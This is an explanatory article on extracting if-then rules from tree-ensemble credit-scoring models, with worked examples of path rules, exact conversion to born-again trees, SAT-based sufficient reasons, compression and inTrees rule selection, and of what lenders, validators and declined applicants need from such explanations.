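# Rule extraction from tree ensembles as an explanation of credit decisions

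## Retail credit models and the people who review them

Rule extraction rewrites a trained machine-learning model as if-then statements that a person can read. In retail lending (credit cards, personal loans, mortgages and other loans to individuals), the model is often a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. An extracted rule might be "if the applicant uses more than 50% of their card limit and missed a payment in the past year, the risk of default is high." Rule extraction aims to recover some of the readability that lenders lose when they move from one short formula to hundreds of trees. For this to work, the rules must match the model closely enough to deserve trust, and people who did not build the model must understand its decisions better with the rules than without them.

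### From application to decision

The process starts with underwriting. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a text for examiners at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, describes this as deciding whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get a loan. The lender collects features of the applicant from the application form and from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. Typical features are income, time in the current job, recent missed payments and card utilisation (the share of the card limit in use). A model that the lender has fitted to past loans then uses these features to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay, usually within a fixed period such as twelve months.

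The lender also needs a cut-off. Suppose a loan of £1,000 earns £80 if the borrower repays and loses £600 if the borrower defaults. With a probability of default p, the expected gain is 80(1 − p) − 600p, which is positive only while p is below 80/680, or about 12%. A lender that wants to grow, or that expects a recession, will pick a different cut-off. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), banks set cut-offs to fit their own appetite for risk and decide where in the process to use the score. An applicant with a 14% probability of default can fail at one lender and pass at another that uses the same model. A full explanation of a decline also has to include the cut-off, which is easy to forget when a rule gives only a probability.

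Lenders have long calculated the probability of default with logistic regression. Each feature has a weight, the weights add up to z, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z). In an invented example, z starts at −3.0, rises by 1.2 if card utilisation is above 50%, and rises by 0.9 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year. An applicant with neither high utilisation nor a missed payment has a 4.7% probability of default. High utilisation alone raises it to 14%, and the two together raise it to 29%. A scorecard is the same formula with the weights rescaled to points that anyone can add up by hand.

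In this formula, a missed payment multiplies every applicant's odds of default by e^0.9, or about 2.5. This makes the scorecard easy to read, but if missed payments matter mainly for people who are already close to their card limits, the formula won't reflect that unless an analyst thinks to add a term for the combination.

### One tree, then hundreds

A decision tree finds such combinations by itself. It sorts loans by a series of splits, each of which tests one feature against a threshold, until every loan has reached an end point, or leaf. The tree's output for a new applicant is the default rate among the past loans in the same leaf. Here is an invented tree for 1,000 past loans, 100 of which defaulted:

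| Tests on the way to the leaf | Loans | Defaults | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation above 50%; missed payment in past year | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Utilisation above 50%; no missed payment | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| Utilisation 50% or below; under a year in job | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Utilisation 50% or below; a year or more in job | 500 | 14 | 2.8% |

To grow the tree, the algorithm tries the available features and many thresholds at each split and keeps the pair that best separates defaulters from the rest. A common measure for comparing splits is Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the default rate in a group. It is 0.180 for all 1,000 loans. The split on utilisation produces two groups with default rates of 22% and 4.9%, and their weighted average impurity is 0.168. The algorithm chooses the best split at each step without considering later splits. The 50% utilisation threshold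 came from this sample of loans rather than the lender's credit policy, and a different sample might have produced 46% or 55%.

That sensitivity is the main reason for using many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the loans, drawn with replacement, and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The forest's output is the average of the trees' outputs, or their majority vote. If one tree's output for a given applicant has variance σ² from sample to sample, and any two trees' outputs have correlation ρ, then the average of B trees has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. With a correlation of 0.3 and 500 trees, the variance is about 30% of a single tree's. More trees would hardly lower it further, but less correlated trees would, which is why the algorithm chooses features at random.

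Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. The algorithm starts from the log-odds of the overall default rate, then fits a small tree to the residuals, which are the actual outcomes (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the current predicted probabilities. With a 10% default rate, a borrower who defaulted starts with a residual of 0.9 and one who repaid starts with −0.1. The algorithm adds a fraction of the new tree's output to a running total and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds, then converts the final total to a probability with the same logistic formula as a scorecard. Each leaf therefore holds a small correction to the running total, rather than a default rate as in a single tree. A loan officer can do very little with a rule such as "if utilisation is above 50% and a payment was missed, add 0.04", though it may describe one leaf accurately.

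Tree ensembles usually predict better than single trees. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, a large US survey. On respondents outside the training data, a small single tree with four rules explained 28% of the variation in income, while a boosted ensemble of 500 trees with 32,000 rules explained 55%. The paper cites Leo Breiman, the statistician who gave random forests their standard form, who graded them A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

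Evidence from credit points the same way, though less directly. At the Bank of Italy, Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio compared the statistical model that the bank uses to assess firms with several machine-learning models. Deep learning ranked risky firms better than the statistical model did, and tree ensembles did better still, but the comparison did not cover retail borrowers. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied retail-type lending, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Logistic regression reached 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Alcarva also tested gradient boosting and found that the more flexible models were more accurate. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning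 Models Factsheet* (2026) from FinRegLab, a US research organisation, attributes the advantage of machine learning to nonlinear and context-specific relationships, the kind that the scorecard above leaves out.

Jung and Bracke (2019), of the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), estimated default models on data from 6 million UK mortgages. The linear model and the machine-learning model had much the same main drivers, with the age of the mortgage first in both, so a ranking of important features would have made them look nearly alike. But the plot of interest rate against predicted risk was a straight line for the linear model and an irregular scatter for the machine-learning model. Much of the difference lay in how risk moved as a feature changed, which a rule with a threshold is at least meant to describe.

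### How many lenders use tree ensembles

The best recent evidence comes from workshops that European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors held with 13 banks in 2025. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that decision tree-based models were the main type of AI these banks used for credit scoring, but they warn against generalising from such a small sample to the whole sector. According to the annex, ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. Those ten were about 67% of the large, directly supervised banks that had reported such a system in production, which implies a total of only about fifteen, out of roughly 110 banks that report to the ECB. Banks tended to run the new models beside their older tools, at least at first.

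*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all AI uses, with random forests and single trees among the next most common types. That figure covers all of finance, from fraud detection to insurance pricing, so it doesn't measure how common the technique is in lending. FinRegLab finds that uncertainty about regulation and implementation has held back small and mid-sized US banks in particular, so smaller lenders may well lag.

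The Bank of England survey found that 81% of firms using AI already had some explainability method. The most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks the features, and Shapley values (64%), which divide a prediction among the features, but neither gives the reader a threshold.

### The vocabulary of rules

A condition is one test of a feature against a threshold, such as "card utilisation above 50%". A path rule combines all the conditions from a tree's root to one leaf with that leaf's output, so each row of the table above is a path rule. Every applicant lands in exactly one leaf of every tree, so path rules never overlap within a tree but always overlap across an ensemble.

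A collection of rules can be a rule set or a rule list. In a rule set, the order does not matter and several rules may apply to the same applicant, so they must be combined, for example by a vote or a weighted sum. In a rule list, the reader starts at the top and uses the first rule that applies. This gives a single answer, but the fifth rule, for example, holds only for applicants to whom none of the first four applied, so a reader who takes it out of context will misread it.

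A rule's coverage is the share of loans that meet its conditions, and its precision is the share of those loans for which its prediction is correct. In the table, "utilisation 50% or below and a year or more in the job: will repay" covers 50% of loans with a precision of 97.2%. Predicting "will repay" for every loan would be right 90% of the time. Rules that predict repayment easily reach high precision in credit data because most people repay.

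Fidelity measures how often, or how closely, the extracted rules give the same output as the original model, whereas precision compares the rules with what borrowers did. Suppose a lender's ensemble scores 90 of the 100 loans in the table's first row above the cut-off. The rule "decline" then has 90% fidelity on those loans, although only 40 of the borrowers defaulted. A rule can also match borrowers' outcomes well and the model poorly. Somebody who wants to know what the lender's system does needs rules with high fidelity, while a credit analyst looking for patterns in defaults may care more about precision.

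Some methods extract rules directly from the trees. Others fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex model's predictions, using only the complex model's inputs and outputs. A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives a different prediction from the complex model for one applicant in twenty, and a reviewer can't tell from its rules which applicants those are.

### Who has to understand the model, and what they need to know

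*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, separates global explanation, which describes a model's overall behaviour, from local explanation, which identifies the inputs behind one output. Developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while a customer who has received a credit decision wants a local one. Jung and Bracke also ask for something harder, an account of how the model would behave on cases unlike any in its data. If an interest rate is well outside the range of past loans, a linear model extends its line, but a machine-learning model has no line to extend, so someone has to test how it behaves there.

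A set of extracted rules might describe both the model as a whole and, through the rules that apply to one applicant, an individual decision. These uses need different evidence. High average fidelity may satisfy a reader of the whole set, but the rules can still disagree with the model for a particular applicant.

The people in the table below did not build the model but must judge it, explain it or live with its result.

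| Reader | Question | What rules would have to make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model validator | Does the model rely on sensible relationships, and where does it break down? | Finding a faulty feature or threshold |
| Risk committee | What drives approvals and losses, and what are the model's limits? | Challenging the model without reading code |
| Loan officer | Does this output make sense for this applicant? | Telling a sound output from one to override or escalate |
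| Complaints handler | Why did we decline this person, and did we make a mistake? | Giving the true reason and spotting an error |
| Supervisor | Can the bank show how inputs lead to decisions, and are the results sound and lawful? | Checking the bank's account against the model |
| Declined applicant | What in my file counted against me, and what would change the answer? | Acting on the explanation and getting a different result |

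Validators work independently of the developers and check that a model is conceptually sound. In the United States, three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance that validators refer to with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April 2026. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 1997 examination guide to credit scoring models. Committees have less time and training than validators but carry the responsibility. In the Bank of England survey, 72% of firms made executive leadership accountable for AI, while 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because other companies had built the models.

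How much a loan officer can do depends on the lender. The 2011 US guidance expected business staff to question a model's assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense. At the banks in the ECB workshops, the model generally supported a human decision, except for small retail loans, which some banks approved or declined automatically. Some banks counted an employee's explanation of the decision to a customer who asked as human involvement. At fintech lenders, according to Cometa's *Fintech and Traditional Banks*, people often oversee only escalated cases, so the complaints handler may well be the first person to look at the file.

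Readable rules could even mislead supervisors. In Alcarva's data, none of the models used sensitive attributes, but the disparate-impact ratio (a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's) was 0.67 under logistic regression and 0.58 under the neural network. A rule based only on utilisation and time in the job looks harmless, and the disparity shows up only when someone compares approval rates by group.

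Most of these readers are not technical. Wilson, in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, finds that most of the six stakeholder groups it covers are not technical either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that people can follow only about seven rules at once, which would severely limit any summary of an ensemble. In the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, staff of the FCA and the Bank of England argue for "sufficient interpretability", where the right amount may depend on the use and on who is asking. That seems right, but it means that we learn little about how well an explanation works for complaints handlers by testing it on data scientists.

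The declined applicant probably needs the most precise explanation. For laypeople, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour counterfactuals, which state a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a lower level of debt. These are easy to find with the single tree above. An applicant with 55% utilisation and no missed payments has a 13% probability of default and fails a 12% cut-off, but would pass at 49% utilisation. In an ensemble, the same drop crosses the thresholds of some trees but not others, so an applicant who pays down a card because an extracted rule put the threshold at 50% may apply again and still be declined.

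## Converting trees and forests into equivalent rules

An applicant can safely act on a threshold in a rule only if the rule matches the model for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the lender's data. An exact conversion meets that standard. It rewrites the trees without using the loan data, so its fidelity doesn't need to be estimated. Three small trees turn into four short rules below, but a forest of 500 trees may need more rules than any computer could store.

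### From one tree to its path rules

Software can store a tree as a table with one row per node. The row holds the feature that the node tests, the threshold, the row numbers of the two child nodes and, if the node is a leaf, its output. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, gives a short procedure that turns such a table into rules:

1. Start at the root with an empty list of conditions.
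2. At a leaf, write down the list together with the leaf's output. That is one path rule.
3. At any other node, make two copies of the list. Add "feature at most threshold" to one copy and "feature above threshold" to the other.
4. Go to the two child nodes, each with its own copy, and repeat from step 2.

A deep tree often tests the same feature several times on one path, so each extracted rule can be simplified by keeping only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit on each feature. A path that tests "utilisation above 30", "debt-to-income at most 45", "utilisation above 50" and "utilisation at most 80" becomes "utilisation above 50 and at most 80, debt-to-income at most 45". The same applicants satisfy the simplified rule, because anyone above 50 is also above 30. The threshold of 30 disappears from this rule but remains in the rule set, because at least one rule from the other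 side of that split still has 30 as its upper limit.

Only one path rule per tree applies to any applicant, so a tree's output can be written as the sum Σ v_k · I_k(x), where v_k is the output of rule k, and I_k(x) is 1 when applicant x meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise. The output of a random forest of T trees is the sum over all the rules of all the trees, divided by T. Liu and colleagues build their selection method on this property. Boosted trees have the same form, except that the sum is not divided by T, and a starting value and a final logistic step are added.

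So the path rules contain every feature and threshold that the trees used, including any that are there only because of chance patterns in the sample. Deng also suggests two ways to depart from the exact conversion. Because each tree in a forest learns from only part of the data, an analyst can keep the conditions and recalculate each rule's output from all the training loans. Alternatively, the analyst can stop at a chosen depth, because the most informative splits tend to come near the root. Either change may describe borrowers better, but the resulting rules are no longer equivalent to the lender's model.

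### Three trees, nine rules, 27 cells

In this invented example, a lender uses a forest of three trees. U is card utilisation in percent, D is debt-to-income (monthly debt payments as a percentage of income) and M is months since the last missed payment. The lender declines an application if the trees' average output is 0.15 or more.

| Tree | Conditions | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| A | U at most 60, D at most 35 | 0.04 |
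| A | U at most 60, D above 35 | 0.12 |
| A | U above 60 | 0.30 |
| B | D at most 40, M above 24 | 0.05 |
| B | D at most 40, M at most 24 | 0.20 |
| B | D above 40 | 0.25 |
| C | U at most 50 | 0.06 |
| C | U above 50, M above 12 | 0.15 |
| C | U above 50, M at most 12 | 0.35 |

An applicant with U = 55, D = 38 and M = 18 gets 0.12 from tree A, 0.20 from tree B and 0.15 from tree C. The average is 0.157, and the lender declines. The nine rules together reproduce this score exactly, but no single rule explains it, and the rule from tree A alone would have led to an approval.

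Rules for the decision itself come from the thresholds where the forest's output can change. The trees use two thresholds on each feature: 50 and 60 for U, 35 and 40 for D, and 12 and 24 for M. These divide each feature into three intervals, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. Two applicants in the same cell pass and fail the same tests, so they get the same score, and a table of 27 averages can represent the whole forest.

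| U | D | M at most 12 | M above 12, at most 24 | M above 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 50 | at most 35 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| at most 50 | above 35, at most 40 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.077 |
| at most 50 | above 40 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| above 50, at most 60 | at most 35 | 0.197 | 0.130 | 0.080 |
| above 50, at most 60 | above 35, at most 40 | 0.223 | 0.157 | 0.107 |
| above 50, at most 60 | above 40 | 0.240 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
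| above 60 | at most 35 | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.167 |
| above 60 | above 35, at most 40 | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.167 |
| above 60 | above 40 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

Fifteen of the 27 cells have a value of at least 0.15. They are all nine cells with U above 60 and six in the middle band, with none at U of 50 or less.

### Four rules for the same decisions

Four overlapping rules cover those fifteen cells and no others. An applicant who meets any of them is declined, and everyone else is approved. One can check that a rule never declines someone the forest would approve by averaging the lowest output each of the three trees can give an applicant who meets the rule.

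| Decline if | Lowest from A | Lowest from B | Lowest from C | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U above 60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| U above 50, D above 40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.173 |
| U above 50, D above 35, M at most 24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.157 |
| U above 50, M at most 12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.197 |

The rules are much shorter than the cells they came from, but they lead to the same decisions. "U above 60" needs no limit on D or M because all nine cells in that band lead to a decline. The rules with D above 40 and with M at most 12 came from the middle band, where U is at most 60. Dropping that upper limit adds only people with U above 60, whom the lender declines anyway.

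The rule with three conditions started as the single cell containing the applicant with U = 55, D = 38 and M = 18. This cell has six limits: U above 50 and at most 60, D above 35 and at most 40, and M above 12 and at most 24. Removing "U at most 60" adds people whom the rule "U above 60" already covers. Removing "D at most 40" adds people with U above 50 and D above 40, and removing "M above 12" adds people with U above 50 and M at most 12. Separate rules cover both groups. The other three limits have to stay because they exclude applicants who would be approved. The average would be 0.127 if this applicant's utilisation fell to 50, 0.130 if D were 35, and 0.107 if M were above 24.

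Only this rule applies to the applicant, because each of the others requires U above 60, D above 40 or M at most 12, and the applicant has U = 55, D = 38 and M = 18. Breaking any one of this rule's conditions is therefore enough for an approval, so the applicant can rely on the 50% utilisation threshold. Approval is harder for someone with U = 55, D = 45 and M = 6, because three of the rules apply at once. Cutting D to 35 would break two of them, but "U above 50, M at most 12" would still apply, with a score of 0.197. Paying the card down to 50% utilisation would break all three.

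The four rules omit the score. "U above 50, D above 35, M at most 24" covers applicants whose probability of default is anywhere from 0.157 to 0.300, and a lender that sets interest rates by risk needs the specific probability. The rules are also valid for only one cut-off. If the lender raised it from 0.15 to 0.16, the three-condition rule would disappear, along with the thresholds of 35 and 24, because the only cell that no other rule covers would become an approval. At a cut-off of 0.14, "U above 50, D above 40" would loosen to "D above 40". In both cases, the reasons that a complaints handler would give a customer would change even though the trees had not.

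The score can be kept with just one rule per applicant by taking one path rule from each tree, combining their conditions and averaging their outputs. This gives 27 combinations, which equals the number of cells only by coincidence. Nine contradict themselves, for example by requiring U above 60 and U at most 50, which leaves 18 rules that never overlap. The rule for the applicant with U = 55 contains all six limits and outputs 0.157. The forest therefore has three exact forms: nine path rules whose outputs the reader must average, 18 long rules with scores, or four short rules that give only the decision.

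### How fast the rules multiply

The number of path rules grows in proportion to the number of trees. A tree of depth 6 has up to 2^6 = 64 leaves, and 500 such trees give the 32,000 rules that Liu and colleagues counted. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 89 hours. To work out one applicant's score by hand, the reader would have to find the 500 rules that apply and add up their values.

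The number of rules multiplies instead when each rule combines conditions from all the trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) describes the standard construction: attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. If each of T trees has at most m leaves, the final tree has at most m^T leaves. This bound is 27 for the example and 64^500, a number with more than 900 digits, for 500 trees with 64 leaves each.

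Contradictions remove most of those combinations, and the number of cells sets a second upper limit. That number is the product, over all features, of the number of distinct thresholds plus one. A forest that uses 50 thresholds on each of 20 features has 51^20 cells, or about 10^34, which is too many to tabulate. But neighbouring cells often lead to the same decision and can be merged, as when fifteen cells were reduced to four rules above. The practical questions are how far the cells of a real forest can be merged and how hard it is to find the best way of merging them.

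### Born-again trees

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest single tree, measured by depth or number of leaves, that makes the same decision as the forest for every possible input. Their forests decide by majority vote, but the method needs only a fixed decision in each cell of the input space, so it also suits forests that average their trees' outputs and apply a cut-off.

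The algorithm works on blocks of neighbouring cells. If every cell in a block has the same decision, the block needs no splits. Otherwise the algorithm tries each threshold that cuts the block in two, finds the best tree for each part, and joins the two trees with one split. It stores the result for every block it solves. Two shortcuts keep the search manageable. A part of a block never needs a deeper tree than the whole block, which rules out many candidates early. When the aim is to minimise depth, the algorithm can also use binary search on a feature's thresholds instead of trying them all.

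For the three-tree example, a born-again tree can first approve everyone with U at most 50 and decline everyone with U above 60. Of the rest, it declines those with M at most 12, then those with D above 40, and then approves those with D at most 35. Finally, it splits the remaining applicants at M = 24. No tree could use fewer than these six splits and seven leaves, because each of the six thresholds separates some approval from a neighbouring decline and so must appear at least once. The path to the decline for U = 55, D = 38 and M = 18 has six conditions, where the overlapping rule needed three, because paths in a tree cannot overlap. A reader may prefer the rule for explaining one decision and the tree for checking that every case has been considered.

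Vidal and colleagues grouped continuous features into ten bands, then tested the method on six public data sets using forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of three. One data set holds credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a contest in explainable machine learning. The table gives the average number of leaves for four of the data sets.

| Data | Forest, all trees | Born-again tree, least depth | Born-again tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
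|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |

On the credit data, a single tree with 39 leaves replaced ten trees with 47 in total, which is encouraging. The diabetes and breast cancer forests were somewhat larger, but their exact equivalent trees were much larger than the forests. The breast cancer forest had about 30% more leaves than the credit forest, but its smallest equivalent tree had more than 20 times as many leaves as the credit forest's.

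Pruning explains much of the gap. Many splits in a born-again tree serve only to copy the forest's behaviour for combinations of features that no borrower in the training data has. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had training samples on only one side, the FICO tree fell to about 16 leaves, and its accuracy on new cases stayed at 69.7%, the same as the forest's. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to make the same decision as the forest for an applicant unlike any in the training data. Pruning therefore removes the splits that describe how the forest behaves outside its data, which is the behaviour Jung and Bracke want explained.

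Computing the tree took a fraction of a second for the FICO data. For the breast cancer data, it took 39 seconds to minimise depth and 23 minutes to minimise the number of leaves. Time grew exponentially with the number of features and much more slowly with the number of trees. It fell with more training data, because the trees then agreed more and used fewer distinct thresholds. A faster version still reproduces the forest exactly but doesn't guarantee the smallest tree. It samples 1,000 cells from a block to choose a split, and uses an optimisation solver to prove that the forest's prediction is the same throughout a block before making it a leaf. Its trees were about 20% larger on average. It finished within a minute on a data set with 50 features and more than 130,000 records, but the forests were still far smaller than those in commercial use.

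Conversion can be expected to become difficult at larger sizes, because Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Even checking that a given tree matches the forest is NP-hard. This second result is the bigger problem for a validator, who may receive a tree that a vendor claims is equivalent to the forest. One applicant on whom the two differ would disprove the claim, but confirming it may require searching an enormous number of cells.

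The small example doesn't show this difficulty because each tree's output rises with U and D and falls as M grows, so all three trees reach their lowest outputs at the same corner of any rule's region. In a real forest, one tree's lowest output may require an income above £30,000 and another's an income below £25,000. Averaging the lowest outputs then gives a value that no applicant can have, and finding the lowest possible average requires a search.

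### Minimal reasons for a single decision

A complaints handler needs to explain only one decline, not the whole forest. In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) compute a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation. This is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee.

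They find one by looking for counterexamples. The method turns every path rule into a logical implication of the form "if the conditions hold, this tree votes for this class." It cuts each feature at all the thresholds in the forest, as with the cells above, and gives each interval a true-or-false variable. It then adds a constraint that some other class wins the vote, fixes the applicant's values, and passes everything to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. With all the features fixed, there can be no solution. The method then frees one feature at a time. If the solver still finds no counterexample, the feature is unnecessary and stays free; otherwise the method fixes it again.

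For U = 55, D = 38 and M = 18, freeing M lets the solver find an approval at M = 30, with a score of 0.107. Freeing only D or only U also allows an approval. The only sufficient reason therefore contains all three features, so it is correct but does little to summarize the decision.

With U = 55, D = 45 and M = 6, freeing M produces no counterexample, because the score cannot fall below 0.173. Freeing either U or D after that would produce one, so the reason is "U = 55 and D = 45". If the method had freed D first, the reason would have been "U = 55 and M = 6", which is also minimal. Two lenders with the same forest could therefore give this applicant different reasons, and both would be correct. The reason depends on the order in which the method frees the features, which the lender has to choose.

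The reason "U = 55" also doesn't tell a customer whether 54 would have helped. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) addresses this by widening each fixed value to the largest range that keeps the guarantee. For the applicant with D = 38, the widened reason is U above 50, D above 35 and M at most 24, which is the three-condition rule from the example. A method can therefore get from one applicant to a general rule without listing the cells.

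Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a forest's prediction is D^P-complete. D^P problems combine two hard questions, in this case whether the set has no counterexample and whether one appears whichever feature is removed. Their proof takes any logical formula written as an "or" of "and" terms and builds a forest that behaves identically. Each of the n terms gets a tree that votes yes when the term is true, and n − 1 extra trees always vote yes, so one true term is enough to give a majority of n votes out of 2n − 1. Reasoning about forests is therefore at least as hard as reasoning about these formulas.

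According to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021), testing whether a rule always implies a forest's decision is coNP-complete, and deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is harder still. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found a gap in an earlier proof of this last result and supplied a complete one. The rule test is quick for a single tree.

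Bassan and colleagues also found that ensembles are easier to explain exactly when they have few trees. With a small, fixed number of trees, it is feasible to build the combined tree described earlier and read the answers from it, as in the example with three. Making the trees smaller does not help, since the problems stay intractable even for trees of constant size. On this theory, a bank that wants exact explanations would do better with five deep trees than with 500 shallow ones, although gradient boosting normally uses many shallow trees.

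Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, however. Izza and Marques-Silva ran their method on forests of 100 trees, with depths between 3 and 8, for 32 public data sets. On a laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three data sets. The slowest cases came from problems with many classes, whereas a credit decision has two. In 96% of 8,746 cases, the method was faster than Anchor, a popular tool that estimates such reasons by sampling and offers no guarantee. Computing an exact reason for one decision therefore looks practical for forests of ordinary size.

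The logical encoding counts the trees' votes, but scikit-learn, the standard Python library, averages their probabilities, as the three-tree example does. Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify the library to get voting forests. A lender with an averaging forest needs a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic, and they found that kind of encoding slower.

### Progress since then

In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) compile a whole voting forest into a logical circuit of "and" and "or" gates that is true exactly when the forest chooses a given class. They can use a more restricted form of the circuit to list every sufficient reason for a decision, including reasons with ranges, and every way to reverse the decision with the fewest changes. If a decision about an applicant had two equally good reasons, the lender could then see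 both.

An earlier approach turns the forest into a decision graph, a tree whose branches can rejoin. For 100 trees of depth 4 on one data set, the graph had 1.4 million nodes and took about 30 minutes to build. Ji and Darwiche's basic circuit had about 6,200 nodes and took 0.3 seconds. The restricted form of the circuit takes more computation to build, and they acknowledge that SAT methods can still handle more trees.

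Other recent work deals with the loss of the score. A sufficient reason guarantees only the class, so an applicant who matches it could have a probability of default barely above the cut-off or far above it. For gradient-boosted trees, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends the logical approach to the model's confidence. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, shrink the ensemble without changing any decision or probability. They replace each tree with its smallest equivalent and merge trees that always give the same answer, adding their weights together.

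On the FICO data, with 100 trees of depth 3, about 78% of the leaves remained, which amounts to as many as 620 path rules. Lossless compression therefore seems unlikely to produce something a risk committee could read. The method also requires trees whose leaves output only yes or no, as in the boosting method AdaBoost. McTavish and colleagues leave the continuous leaf values used in modern gradient boosting to future work.

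*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) measures how much larger a compressed ensemble must be to match the original exactly rather than almost exactly. The method builds new trees, discards redundant ones, and then searches for an input on which the small ensemble and the original disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input as a constraint and tries again. It stops when it can prove that no such input exists. On the FICO data, the method reduced a random forest of 100 trees of depth 2 to 58 trees, or up to 232 path rules, while keeping the same decision for every possible input. Allowing it to build new trees made almost no difference.

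They then exempted inputs on which the forest's margin between the two classes was 0.1 or less. Three trees were then enough, with at most twelve path rules. Akkerman and colleagues justify the exemption by noting that equally accurate models often disagree on such inputs, so copying the forest there only preserves an arbitrary choice. This is a fair statistical point, but in lending the exempted cases are the applicants close to the cut-off, like the one who scored 0.157 against a limit of 0.15, and they have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

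## Selecting a short rule set from thousands of rules

Even lossless compression of a small credit forest leaves hundreds of path rules. Selection algorithms get down to ten or twenty by not requiring the rules to match the forest for every applicant. They score a pool of candidate rules on data and discard nearly all of them.

The source of the candidate rules and the target used to score them determine what the selected rules describe. The candidates can come from the lender's own forest or from new trees grown for the purpose. The algorithm can score them against what borrowers did or against what the forest predicted. Several of the best-known methods originally used borrowers' observed outcomes, which rewards precision on those outcomes rather than fidelity to the forest.

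### inTrees

Deng's inTrees takes its candidate rules from the paths of an existing forest and measures each rule's frequency (its coverage), error (one minus its precision) and length (its number of conditions).

In the first example, 100 of the 1,000 past loans defaulted. A forest trained on them might contain the path rule "if utilisation is above 50%, a payment was missed in the past year, time in the job is under a year and debt-to-income is above 20%, predict default". If 40 loans meet all four conditions and 25 of them defaulted, the rule has a frequency of 4%, an error of 37.5% and a length of four.

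inTrees then tries to shorten the rule. It removes one condition at a time, starting with the last, and calculates the relative increase in error, (new error − old error) / old error. If the increase is below a limit such as 5%, the condition goes and the new error becomes the baseline for the next test.

| Condition tested | Loans covered without it | Defaults | Error | Relative increase | Result |
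|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income above 20% | 50 | 31 | 38.0% | 1.3% | Drop |
| Under a year in job | 100 | 40 | 60.0% | 58% | Keep |
| Missed payment in past year | 120 | 37 | 69.2% | 82% | Keep |
| Utilisation above 50% | 80 | 39 | 51.3% | 35% | Keep |

The shorter rule covers 5% of loans with an error of 38%. Deng does not optimise the order of the tests, so a different order can produce a different rule. Small increases in error compound because the baseline is updated after each removal. Five removals that each raise the error by 4.9% raise it by 27% in total.

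Deng shows the benefit on simulated data about a team that wins only if exactly one of two particular players takes part. A forest of 100 trees produced 1,835 distinct combinations of conditions. One rule included a condition about a third player, who had no effect on the result. Removing that condition raised the rule's frequency from 7% to 22% without increasing its error. The final three-line list stated the winning condition exactly.

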